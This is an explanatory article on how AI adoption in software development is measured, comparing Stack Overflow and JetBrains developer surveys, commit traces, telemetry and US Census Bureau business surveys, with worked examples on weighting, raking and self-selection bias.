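# Measuring AI adoption in software development: surveys, usage records, commits and first-hand accounts

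## What an adoption figure counts

AI adoption in software development means the use of AI by programmers, and by their projects and firms, to write, change, test or explain code. It took off in the early 2020s with tools that offered to finish a line as the programmer typed it. Since 2025, newer programs that can take on a whole task by themselves have changed what counts as use. Adoption figures from statistical agencies, software companies and academics range from a few percent to nearly 100 percent. Economists and officials have to interpret these figures to judge how fast AI is changing work.

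Programmers write software as text, called code, and usually keep it in a repository, a shared store that holds every past version. A *commit* is a set of changes recorded there with a name, a date and a short note. A *coding assistant* suggests or explains code while a person writes it, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. A *coding agent* takes a task described in ordinary language and carries it out in several steps, editing files and running commands itself. Many of these tools keep *telemetry*, usage records logged automatically, such as the number of suggestions a programmer accepted in a day.

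Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from the company that makes the Claude models, describes the move from chatbots to agents inside a single firm. Until about 2025, staff copied short snippets from a chatbot into their text editors. Then agents began to edit files directly, and now staff hand them hours of work at a time.

### Conflicting accounts

Programmers disagree about how common AI use is. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that, as of January 2026, Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had written no code for more than two months. Two weeks later, Spotify's co-CEO, Gustav Söderström, said on an earnings call that the company's best developers "have not written a single line of code since December" (Fortune, 2026).

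Adoption looked different that same month on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In *Estimating % of dev using coding assistants*, japoneris asked readers how many people around them had taken up agents, because japoneris's own colleagues did little more than occasionally ask GitHub's assistant, Copilot, a question. One commenter cited company statistics showing that about 3% of the developers there had used such tools more than twice. Another guessed that most startups were at 100%.

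All of these people could be reporting accurately, but it is a mistake for a speaker to generalise from colleagues to everyone. Cherny was describing one person, who also runs the team that builds the tool. Söderström was describing a group that Spotify had picked out as its best. The 3% comes from a single employer, and employers differ widely. *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, an essay by a programmer who came to agents reluctantly, compares the split to an older one over testing methods and working in pairs, when two camps seemed to live in "parallel universes". A colleague of the essayist suspects that some organisations work in ways that make success with agents impossible, so sceptics there would be right about what they see.

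### Unit, period and threshold

Turning accounts like these into a percentage requires at least four choices: what to count (the unit), what period to cover, how much use qualifies as adoption (the threshold), and how much weight to give each answer.

An adoption figure can count people, projects, firms or lines of code, and a figure for one does not convert into a figure for another. According to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, professional developers reported in mid-2026 that agents fully wrote about 47% of their code on average. Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, turned that average over people into a share of the world's code. The two percentages match only if every developer writes the same amount of code, and heavy users of agents may well produce more than their colleagues.

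A single user can be enough for a whole project or firm to count as an adopter. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon, Degueule and colleagues (2026) looked for marks that coding agents leave in 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of the projects had adopted agents. A project with forty contributors can be counted even if only one of them uses an agent. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) draws on a US Census Bureau survey that asks whether a business has used AI to develop goods or services in the past two weeks, and a company of thousands could truthfully answer "yes" because of one team's use.

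An adoption figure based on lines of code needs a rule for what goes in the numerator and denominator, even though lines look like the most solid unit. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* defined the share for code completion as the characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions, divided by those characters plus the ones they typed by hand. It excluded copied and pasted text, which makes the share higher.

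The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its main codebase as of May 2026, while its leaders have put the figure at 90% or more with scripts and experimental code included. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated in October 2025 that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and about 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide figure was probably nearer 90% than 50% if it included every script that someone ran once and threw away. The share also depends on whether the count covers what agents produce or what ends up in the finished product. In SWE-chat, a dataset of 6,000 recorded agent sessions whose abstract appears in Kilo's *The AI Coding Revolution Hasn't Started Yet*, only 44% of the code that agents produced remained in what users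 committed.

An adoption figure depends on the length of the period covered by the question and on the date the data was collected. More people will have used a tool in the past year than in the past week, so a longer period can only raise the figure. The date matters because adoption can change quickly. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. When the share changes that fast, a figure without a date is close to useless, and two surveys half a year apart can give different results and both be accurate.

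An adoption figure also depends on its threshold, the amount of use that makes someone a "user". For a person, that might be trying a tool once or running an agent every day. Projects vary just as widely. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same team as *Agentic Much?*, describes some repositories with a handful of agent commits and others where agents helped write most of the commits. No single cutoff is likely to suit everyone. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a proposal for measuring AI use inside companies, notes that what counts as deep use plausibly varies with the job, the industry and the task.

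### Breadth and intensity

Distinguishing breadth from intensity clears up much of the confusion about adoption figures. *Breadth* is the share of people, projects or firms that use AI at all. *Intensity* is how much of their work those users do with AI. *Diffusion*, the spread of adoption through a population over time, involves both. A yes-or-no question about use measures only breadth. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses such a question to study European workplaces, and acknowledges that the answers don't show how often or how deeply people use the tools.

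An April 2026 exchange about Google, which Willison (2026) collected on his weblog, shows how easily people can argue about AI adoption using different measures. Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer, had heard from a friend who was a Google director that the company's engineers were split the same way as the rest of the industry: 20% were power users of agents, 20% refused outright, and 60% still used chat-style tools. Addy Osmani of Google answered that over 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding weekly. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called Yegge's post completely false. The 75% figure for new code came out eleven days later.

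Yegge complained mostly about how intensively engineers use AI, and Osmani replied with how many use it. An engineer who gives an agent one small job every Friday belongs in Osmani's 40,000 but not among Yegge's power users. The 75% figure doesn't settle how intensively most engineers use AI, since a minority of very heavy users could supply most of the lines. The claim that a fifth of Google's engineers refuse AI does concern how many use it, but Yegge's side supported it only with one friend's impression and some later anonymous messages. Osmani's number would be stronger evidence against that claim if it came with the total number of engineers.

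### A team of ten

In an invented team of ten programmers, nine use AI at least once a week and seven use it every working day. Agents write 90, 90, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 10, 10 and 0 percent of their code, from the heaviest user to the lightest. The two heaviest users also each produce twice as much code as each of the others. Two of the ten leave a visible note in their commits that an AI tool helped. How far has this team adopted AI?

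| What the investigator counts | Result |
|---|---|
| People who use AI weekly | 90% |
| People who use AI daily | 70% |
| Average share of each person's code that agents write | 40% |
| Share of the team's whole code that agents write | 48% |
| People whose commits show visible traces of AI | 20% |

The 40% is the average of the ten people's percentages. The 48% is the agents' share of all the team's lines, assuming that the two heaviest users produce 200 lines each and the other eight people produce 100 each. Agents wrote 360 of the heavy users' 400 lines and 220 of the others' 800, or 580 of 1,200 in all. The team's habits are the same in both rows.

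If all ten team members work in one repository, an investigator who counts projects with traces of AI use will record 100% adoption for a team where adoption by person is 20%. A survey of firms will also count the company as an adopter if it has no other staff.

Real firms show a similar spread. For *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, Verì (2026) interviewed staff at one software company between July and September 2026 and recorded how often they used AI on a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 meant a few times a week and 5 meant most working days. Of the 65 people who answered the standard questionnaire, 69% scored 3 or more, 55% scored 4 or more, and 46% scored 5. Across their ten teams, the share scoring 4 or more ranged from one person in five to five in seven, though in a team of five a single answer changes the share by 20 percentage points.

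An eleventh team had answered an earlier questionnaire that labelled the top of the scale differently, and 31 of its 33 members scored 4 or 5. Including this team would have raised the company's figure from 55% to 68%, so Verì kept the team's results separate.

### Whom the figure covers

So far the investigator has seen all ten people. Usually they see some of them, and then it matters which.

A *sampling frame* is the set of people or things from which a sample can be drawn, such as a customer list, a register of businesses or the public projects on GitHub. Anything outside the frame cannot appear in the sample, however large it is. The choice of frame also affects the adoption figure. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) looked only at newly created projects and found agents "already ubiquitous" there, with a large proportion of projects built almost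 entirely by agents. *Agentic Much?* found adoption of only about a quarter, but it came out five months earlier, so some of the gap is probably due to growth.

*Selection bias* is error that arises when the chance of being observed is linked to the thing under study. If the two heaviest users in the team of ten are too busy to fill in a questionnaire, the average share of agent-written code among the other eight is 27.5%, compared with 40% for the whole team. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, encountered a similar problem in an experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers. Developers who had taken part in an earlier round finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI (plausible range: 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits about 4% faster.

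METR thinks the real gain in speed could be much higher, because self-selection kept some developers and tasks out of its study. The technical publisher O'Reilly explains that the keenest users of AI will no longer work without it, so they can't serve as the comparison group. An adoption study that lost the same people would also underestimate adoption.

*Weighting* means counting some answers more than others so that a sample matches known features of the population. Suppose the two people at 90% build the team's website and the other eight maintain an older program. Both web developers answer the questionnaire, and so do two maintainers, at 40% and 10%. The plain average is 57.5%. Maintainers are 80% of the team but only half of the respondents, so the investigator counts each maintainer's answer four times as much as a web developer's and gets 38%, close to the true figure. This works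 because the two maintainers happen to be fairly typical. If the maintainers at 60% and 50% had replied instead, the same weighting would have given 62%. An investigator can weight by job, country or size of firm when the true proportions are on record. Keenness on AI is much harder to correct for, because there are no records of how common it is in the population.

A *sampling bubble* is a group of similar people whose experience someone takes as evidence about everyone. Two conferences in 2026 show how much such groups can differ. At a summit in San Francisco, the writer of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer met only one person who still wrote more code by hand than with agents. That engineer programs embedded devices (the small computers inside other machines), and even in that work agents produced between a third and a half of the code. At an open-source conference in Minneapolis,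 the writer from Kilo found that most engineers were "still just dabbling", and one asked whether agents could run code.

Kilo sells coding agents and benefits if the market looks mostly untapped, so its account deserves some caution. Both writers could still be right about the people they met. Talking to another hundred people in San Francisco would have strengthened the first writer's impression without making it more accurate for programmers in general.

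### Four kinds of evidence

Nearly all published figures rest on one of four kinds of evidence. Surveys ask people or firms about their own AI use. They can reach people who use no AI, but they depend on memory, candour and who replies. Usage records, which come from telemetry and payments, don't depend on memory, but they usually cover only one company's tools. Staff who know that their employer is counting can also "perform adoption", as *Adoption Telemetry* puts it, by opening a tool they don't rely on. Code repositories can contain what researchers call *attribution traces*, such as a co-author line that names an agent or a settings file written for one. Anyone can check these traces in public code, but plenty of AI use leaves none, and *Agentic Very Much!* reports that a significant amount of agent activity still goes undetected. First-hand accounts, from blog posts to conference conversations,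 are often the only way to learn why a team adopted agents or gave them up, but they almost never come with a count of the people who stayed silent.

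## Surveys of software developers

Of the four kinds of evidence, surveys are the best way to reach large numbers of programmers who use no AI, so estimates of overall adoption usually start with one. The best-known developer surveys come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and JetBrains, which makes code editors and other programming tools. Stack Overflow has run its survey every year since 2011, and JetBrains ran the tenth edition of its Developer Ecosystem Survey in 2026. Both companies have a commercial interest in the results, because JetBrains sells coding agents and Stack Overflow licenses its archive of answers to companies that build AI.

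JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* reports that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* gives a figure of 59% for late April, from a poll of about 1,100 people. A few weeks of growth can't explain a gap that large, so most of it must come from how the two companies found respondents and what they asked them.

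### Stack Overflow's respondents

Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its annual 103-question survey. Anyone can take part, and the company recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Stack Overflow acknowledged in its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) that heavy users of the site are more likely to notice the invitation. According to *Stack Overflow Survey*, a page on the OECD's AI observatory, the survey's purpose is to understand the site's own user base. Those who treat the results as representative of all programmers are mostly people outside the company.

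Stack Overflow's invitation to its 2026 survey, *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026), asked programmers whether they were "AI-pilled", wary, or "sharpening pitchforks". This wording probably attracts people with strong opinions for or against AI and loses the indifferent, so it could push the average either way. A survey entirely about AI is more likely to overstate AI use. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* reprints the organisers' own acknowledgement, about a 2026 survey of 7,258 web developers, that people who already use AI and care about it are more likely to fill in such a survey.

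Survey results also depend on where respondents live. Stack Overflow's survey software blocks people in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea, and the company warned that some people in China might have trouble reaching the survey. Missing answers from China could skew estimates of AI use. JetBrains found that 32% to 35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea generate over 80% of their code with agents, about twice the share in Europe and the UK (16%).

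Fewer than half of the 30,903 respondents answered certain questions about AI. On the results site, 21,115 people answered a question about the size of their employer and 18,876 answered one about job satisfaction, but only 14,428 said how they felt about AI tools and 14,304 said how far they trusted them. If the survey put the AI questions to a random subset of people, the missing answers matter little. If people gave up on a long questionnaire before reaching those questions, or skipped them because the subject bored or annoyed them, the results describe only the people who answered, not all respondents.

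The headline figure of 62% who like using AI is a share of the 14,428 respondents who answered the question. The figure for all respondents would be 29% if everyone else were unfavourable and 82% if everyone else were favourable. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey's own data can't narrow the range. Stack Overflow does not appear to correct for this, since its percentages are plain shares of the answers received (4,564 "very favorable" answers out of 14,428 give the published 31.6%).

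The denominator can also differ between pages about the same survey. The results site reports that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives what appear to be the same figures for people who use AI daily, in which case the 80% excludes everyone who uses it less often. The same announcement reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them every day. That figure is not comparable with JetBrains' 68%, which is a share of all professional developers, including those who never use an agent.

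### JetBrains' respondents

JetBrains puts far more work into making its sample resemble the world's developers. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* reports the company's January 2026 survey of more than 10,000 professionals. JetBrains advertised the survey on Instagram and, in China, on Zhihu, a local platform. The advertisements described it as a survey about the tools developers use for work, to avoid attracting AI enthusiasts or sceptics in particular. They did not mention AI or, for the most part, JetBrains. About 16% of the answers came from the company's own research panel.

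JetBrains also set *quotas*, which required a number of responses from each region in proportion to its number of developers. Quotas keep countries that are easy to reach from being overrepresented, provided the company knows how many developers each region has. Those counts are uncertain. JetBrains (2025) estimated 19.6 million professional developers worldwide for 2024, up from about 13.4 million under its 2023 method, and most of the increase came from the change in method. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem* now gives 20.8 million for 2025. These totals exclude students and hobbyists because JetBrains does not think its data can support an estimate for them.

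The 90% and the 47% come from a different survey, the larger one of May to July, which covered more than 15,000 professional developers. JetBrains weighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its products. JetBrains' *Methodology* (2025) describes the weighting used a year earlier, for 24,534 people. The company recruited through advertisements on about a dozen platforms, referrals and its own channels. It used the answers from outside sources, which lean less towards its customers, as a baseline. It weighted these to match its estimates of the number of professionals in 19 regions, and set students and unemployed people at 17% in every region. From this baseline it calculated the share of developers in each region who use each of more than 30 programming languages, and the shares who use JetBrains products or have never heard of those products.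 Finally, it added the answers from its own channels and from advertisements aimed at users of particular languages, and solved a system of equations for individual weights that would reproduce those shares.

Only some of these targets come from outside the survey. The regional totals rest on a separate estimate of the developer population, but the shares for languages and product familiarity come from people who clicked on an advertisement and finished a questionnaire that took 30 minutes on average. If those people are unusual, the weighted results will be skewed in the same way. The January survey has the same weakness because it took its targets from the 2025 edition. JetBrains says that some bias probably remains, since its customers may be more willing to answer. It multiplied their share of responses by 0.9 to compensate, but that figure is a judgement and isn't derived from the data.

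### Raking, and what it can't reach

A sample usually differs from the population on several traits at once. JetBrains weighted its January survey by region, coding experience and familiarity with JetBrains products. It used *raking*, which means weighting on one trait, then on the next, and repeating until all the totals match the population's.

This example uses two traits and invented numbers to show the method. Suppose 100 developers answer a survey, of whom 20 live in Asia and 70 know the sponsor's products. Among all developers, 50% live in Asia and 40% know the products.

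| Group | Answers | Weighted to match region | Then to match familiarity | After repeating until stable | Agent users among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, knows the products | 10 | 25 | 16 | 13.6 | 90% |
| Asia, doesn't know them | 10 | 25 | 40 | 36.4 | 80% |
| Elsewhere, knows the products | 60 | 37.5 | 24 | 26.4 | 70% |
| Elsewhere, doesn't know them | 20 | 12.5 | 20 | 23.6 | 60% |

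The investigator first corrects for region by multiplying each answer from Asia by 2.5 (50 divided by 20) and each answer from elsewhere by 0.625 (50 divided by 80). The regional shares are now right, but people who know the products still make up 62.5% of the total. Multiplying their answers by 0.64 and everyone else's by 1.6 lowers their share to the correct 40% but raises Asia's to 56%. The investigator then corrects for region again, and then for familiarity again. Each correction upsets the other trait less than the last, and both are right within a few rounds.

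In this sample, 71% use agents. Raking raises the estimate to 74%, because it gives more weight to answers from Asia, where agent use is higher. It also makes one answer from the second row count more than eight times as much as one from the third, so a handful of people can swing the result. For this reason, JetBrains chose its 2025 weights to vary as little as possible.

Raking doesn't use the last column. Suppose that in each of the four groups, people who use agents were twice as likely to answer the survey as people who don't. The true shares of agent users would then be about 82%, 67%, 54% and 43% in the four groups, and about 60% overall. The raked sample would still show 74%, even though it matched the population exactly on region and familiarity.

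Weighting reduces this kind of error only to the extent that the chosen traits correlate with AI use. Region does, judging by the East Asian figures. Seniority does too, since about a quarter of senior developers in JetBrains' data generate more than 80% of their code with agents, compared with a smaller share of juniors. But neither company weights by enthusiasm for AI, which can differ widely between two senior developers in the same country. Keeping AI out of the advertisements probably reduced the error more than the weighting did, because it took effect before people decided whether to respond.

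### What the 47% rests on

The 47% average for code fully written by agents comes from the same summer survey. JetBrains asked developers what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the last month was fully generated by agents, what percentage they had written with some AI assistance, and what percentage they had written with none. They chose a range for each, such as 1%–20% or 21%–40%, and JetBrains used the midpoint as the answer.

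The three averages are 47%, 38% and 27%, which add up to 112%. Part of the excess comes from the use of ranges for answers. A developer whose true split is 95, 3 and 2 would go into the data as 90, 10.5 and 10.5, which makes 111. Inconsistent answers probably explain some of the rest. JetBrains discarded a set of answers only if the lower ends of the ranges added up to more than 150%, or the upper ends to less than 80%. It would have kept the answers of someone who chose 41%–60% for all three categories, which total about 150%. Scaling the averages to add up to 100% would put the agents' share at about 42%. This adjustment is rough because the excess may not be spread evenly over the three categories, but it suggests that the second digit of "47%" means very little.

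Inaccurate recall is a bigger concern than rounding. Few programmers track who wrote which line, and code that an agent drafted and a person then reworked could fit either of the first two categories. JetBrains notes that self-reports may not be fully accurate. First-hand estimates of the time AI saves have the same weakness.

JetBrains sorted developers into three groups by their answers. About 31% are "agentic coders", for whom agents write 84% of the code on average. Another 47% mix agents with assisted writing. The remaining 23% are "manual coders", who write about 75% of their code by hand and leave about 10% to agents. If 90% of developers use agents weekly, then at least 13% of all developers are manual coders who use them weekly. The two JetBrains figures are compatible only because weekly use is such a low threshold.

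### Why one survey found 59% and the other 90%

The gap between the Stack Overflow and JetBrains surveys is wider when both are measured by the same frequency of use. Stack Overflow's 59% for April covers use at any frequency: 37% daily, 13% weekly, and 9% monthly or less often. JetBrains counts only use that is at least weekly. By that measure, Stack Overflow's figure is 50%, and the gap grows from 31 points to 40. Four possible explanations are worth testing against the published breakdowns.

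Wording may explain part of the gap between the Stack Overflow and JetBrains figures. Stack Overflow asked, "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" Respondents could answer that they did not, but used other AI-assisted technology "that is not autonomous". Someone who uses an editor's agent mode and approves every change could reasonably choose that answer. JetBrains counted the use of coding agents "in one form or another", whether on the developer's machine or in the cloud, and a broad reading of "agent" would raise its figure. Its results for individual tools are a slight sign of such a reading. The shares of developers using each of the seven listed products at work were 39%, 21%, 16%, 12%, 9%, 7% and 6%, which add up to 110%. If these tools alone accounted for the 90% of developers counted as using agents, the average user would use only 1.2 of them. Either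 few developers use more than one, or a good part of the 90% comes from other tools.

Wording alone can't explain the gap, however. In the April poll, 16% chose the "not autonomous" answer, 4% said they planned to use agents, and 21% said they used neither agents nor any other AI-assisted technology. Even if everyone in the first two groups counted as an agent user, Stack Overflow's figure for use at any frequency would rise only to 79%, because the other 21% reported using no AI at all.

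The two companies also surveyed different populations. JetBrains included only people in programming jobs, about 90% of them developers or software engineers. Stack Overflow's 1,100 respondents were "developers and working professionals", including students, academic researchers and senior executives. Excluding the non-developers changes the results little. Full-stack developers, who build both the visible and the hidden parts of an application, made up most of the sample, and 40% of them used agents daily and another 11% weekly, almost the same as everyone else. Use differed more in some small groups. Among architects, who design the overall structure of software, 78% used agents at least weekly, compared with 37% of academic researchers. But a gap of nearly 40 points remains between Stack Overflow's ordinary developers and JetBrains'.

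Stack Overflow's figure for at least weekly use of agents rose from 23% in its 2025 survey to 50% in April 2026, or roughly three points a month. JetBrains' survey ran one to three months after the poll, so growth at that pace would account for three to nine points of the difference between them.

The remaining cause, recruitment, is probably the largest, although the published data aren't enough to prove it. The share of people who said they used no AI was 14% in the 2025 survey and 21% in the April 2026 poll. It is unlikely that this share grew by half in a year when agent use nearly doubled. More likely, the poll reached a different mix of people from the annual survey, in which case the rise in agent use from 31% to 59% is also partly due to the change of sample.

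JetBrains' figure is probably the more accurate of the two for professional developers, because the company recruited well beyond its own audience and corrected for the traits it could measure. It is probably still somewhat high, because the definition is broad and some respondents came through JetBrains' own channels, and the company sells agents.

### Questions that changed

A survey repeated every year should measure change better than it measures the level in any one year. If the same kind of people answer the same question each time, the errors stay roughly constant and largely cancel out when years are compared. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports an apparently steady rise in the use of AI tools, from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, but the survey question changed in 2026.

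Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), a chart built from the individual answers, documents the break in the Stack Overflow series. From 2023 to 2025 Stack Overflow asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2025 it split the "yes" answer by frequency, and the least frequent option, "monthly or less often", may have drawn in some people who would earlier have said no. In 2026 it asked about "AI tools or AI agents in your role at work", and people ticked the kinds of tool they used from a list.

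At least two of the 2026 changes raise the figure. A list reminds people of tools they might not have thought of as AI, and "your role at work" covers using a chatbot to draft emails, which "your development process" does not. The narrower mention of work could also lower the figure by excluding people who use AI only on personal projects, but that is probably a small group among professionals.

The definition of a professional developer also changed. Until 2025, Our World in Data counted people who described themselves as developers by profession. Stack Overflow dropped that question in 2026, so the chart now counts people who "create code as a primary part" of their job. A data analyst who writes scripts all day may count only under the new definition, while a lead developer who now mostly reviews other people's work may no longer count. Our World in Data presents all four years as one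 series and lists the changes in its notes. An unknown part of the increase from 2025 to 2026 comes from changes to the questionnaire, which readers will miss if they look only at the line.

Stack Overflow's question on trust shows how large such an effect can be. In July 2025 the company announced the year's results under the title *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). Fifteen months later it reported that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The earlier question offered degrees of trust and distrust. The 2026 question offered these answers:

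| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the four answers that begin with "I trust it". Nearly half of the sample chose the answer about output they can easily verify, which requires so little trust in the tool that a deeply sceptical programmer could choose it too. In 2025 the same person might well have ticked "somewhat distrust". Counting only those who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%, down from 31% the year before. Trust may have risen in 2026, as the tools improved and favourable attitudes outnumbered unfavourable ones by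 almost three to one. But the table can't show whether it did, because the same figures give a rise or a fall depending on which answers are counted as trust.

Stack Overflow keeps its survey questions in a public repository, with a rule that a substantially different question must get a new identifier so that researchers can still interpret the old columns of data. The rule helps people who work with the raw files, but not those who only read a headline comparing this year's percentage with last year's.

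### A shrinking frame

Stack Overflow's survey has a further problem, because AI tools draw developers away from the site where it recruits respondents. Programmers with small questions used to reach Stack Overflow through a web search and see a banner for the survey, but now they ask an AI tool. In the 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions, while 16% said they visited more, to check the sources of AI answers. The share of all developers who visit less is probably higher than 64%, since those who stopped visiting altogether were less likely to be asked.

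The number of responses fell from 65,437 in 2024 to just over 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. A fall in visits would produce this pattern, though a long questionnaire and survey fatigue may also have contributed. If the people who stop visiting are disproportionately heavy users of AI, the sampling frame loses adopters just as adoption spreads, and the survey will understate growth.

The effect could be large. Suppose 80% of developers use agents one year and 90% the next. In the first year, the survey reaches users and non-users equally well and gives the correct figure of 80%. By the second year, users visit the site less often and are half as likely as non-users to see the invitation. The survey then gives 82%, so a ten-point rise looks like a two-point rise.

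The drift could also run the other way. Developers who stay may be the most engaged with new tools, and the email list still reaches people who no longer visit. The sample may also have changed in ways other than AI use. The share of respondents who work in one-person organisations rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a single year. Stack Overflow suggests that agents are helping people to work for themselves, which may be right, but a change in who answers the survey could produce the same increase.

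### Why 30,000 answers can be worth 30

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows why a survey's large size does not guarantee accuracy when people choose for themselves whether to take part. Large surveys are usually defended on the basis of their size because a random sample of 30,000 people would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which seems to leave room for imperfections.

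Meng considers a population of N people, of whom n answer. Each person has a value for the trait in question, here 1 for someone who uses AI and 0 for someone who doesn't. Each person also has a second value, 1 for answering the survey and 0 for not answering. The error, meaning the sample average minus the true average, is exactly

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering and having the trait, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the trait, a measure of how much people differ on it.

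The sample average is the population average of the two values' product, divided by f = n/N, the share of people who answered. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance between answering and the trait, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable such as answering is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term, √((1 − f)/f). This requires no assumption about randomness, so the identity holds for every survey in which people report their own use truthfully.

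Under random sampling, ρ is tiny and shrinks as the population grows, so pollsters can ignore population size. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink, and the calculation must account for population size.

For a survey like Stack Overflow's, suppose that n is 30,000 and N is 40 million, to allow for students, hobbyists and others who write code. Suppose also that 80% of those 40 million people use AI, so σ = √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and that the correlation is 0.005, which looks negligible. The middle term is √(39,970,000/30,000), or about 36.5. The error is 0.005 × 36.5 × 0.4 = 0.073, so the survey's estimate is about 87% when the true figure is 80%.

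A random sample of only about 30 people would have the same typical error, since 0.4/√30 is also 0.073. With JetBrains' count of 20.8 million professional developers in place of 40 million, the error is about 5 points and the equivalent random sample is about 58 people, still a very small sample.

The correlation of 0.005 looks small, but with these numbers it means that about 8 in every 10,000 AI users answered the survey, compared with about 5 in every 10,000 non-users. Users were therefore 1.7 times as likely to respond. An imbalance this large seems entirely possible for a survey whose invitation is about AI, and so does one in the opposite direction for a survey that recruits on a site AI users are leaving.

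Collecting more answers in the same way would not help either. If ten times as many people responded, and users were still 1.7 times as likely to respond, the correlation would rise to about 0.016 and the error would stay at 7 points. The reported margin of error, however, would shrink to almost nothing. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

Meng's figure of 0.005 comes from a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between being a Donald Trump voter and having an answer recorded was about −0.005, which means that Trump's voters were slightly less likely than others to be in the data. With answers from 1% of eligible voters, around 2.3 million people, a correlation of that size would make the estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

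Meng could work out the correlation because the election supplied the true result. It is impossible to estimate from the sample itself, since everyone in the sample answered and there is no one to compare them with. Developer surveys have no election day. What an analyst can do instead, and Meng recommends a version of it, is to try a range of plausible values and see how far the conclusion moves. For the two rival figures on weekly use of agents, that gives:

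| Chance that an agent user responds, relative to a non-user | True share if the survey shows 90% | True share if the survey shows 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 96% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 67% |
| Equal | 90% | 50% |
| Twice | 82% | 33% |
| Three times | 75% | 25% |

Selection alone could produce both results from a true share of 75%, if agent users were three times as likely as non-users to answer JetBrains and only a third as likely to answer Stack Overflow. Those imbalances are large, but the real ones can be smaller because differences in wording and a few weeks of growth would account for part of the gap. The table also shows that selection would change the 90% figure much less than the 50% figure. Even if agent users were twice as likely to respond to the survey that found 90%, more than four in five professional developers would be using agents every week. An imbalance of the same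 size in either direction would move the 50% figure to a third or two thirds.

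## Official surveys of firms and workers

The Stack Overflow and JetBrains surveys reach only people who notice an invitation or an advertisement. Statistical agencies choose which firms to ask from a register of businesses, so a firm's enthusiasm for AI doesn't affect whether it is sampled. But official surveys provide little information about programming, because they cover whole firms or whole workforces and rarely report separately on people who write code. Estimates of AI use at the end of 2025 from the best-known US surveys of firms and workers range from 18% to 78%.

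### How the Census Bureau chooses firms

The main official source in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. As Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so it contacts each firm once every 12 weeks for a year. The survey covers all US businesses outside farming that have employees and take in at least $1,000.

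The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* states that the bureau selects businesses by tax number, so a company with several tax numbers can get several questionnaires. Contractors don't count as employees, and neither do owners who aren't on the payroll. The survey therefore excludes freelance programmers with no staff, even though one-person organisations were a fast-growing group in Stack Overflow's survey.

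The survey is voluntary, and about 90% of firms don't respond, which leaves around 20,000 answers in each round. By the same arithmetic as for the developer surveys, a measured AI adoption rate of 20% would mean a true rate of 14% if AI users were one and a half times as likely to reply as other firms, and 27% if other firms were one and a half times as likely to reply as AI users. The imbalance is probably smaller than in developer surveys, because most of the questions concern revenue, staffing and prices, and few managers would decide whether to reply based on their views on AI.

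The bureau asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. Managers can also answer that they don't know. Each firm counts once in the headline rate, whatever its size.

### The November 2025 change

Until autumn 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". It chose this narrow wording to capture significant use, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys. A manager who had a chatbot draft an email was meant to answer no. In the first results, published in the bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023), 13.8% of businesses in the Information sector used AI. The national rate rose from 3.8% to about 10% over the next two years.

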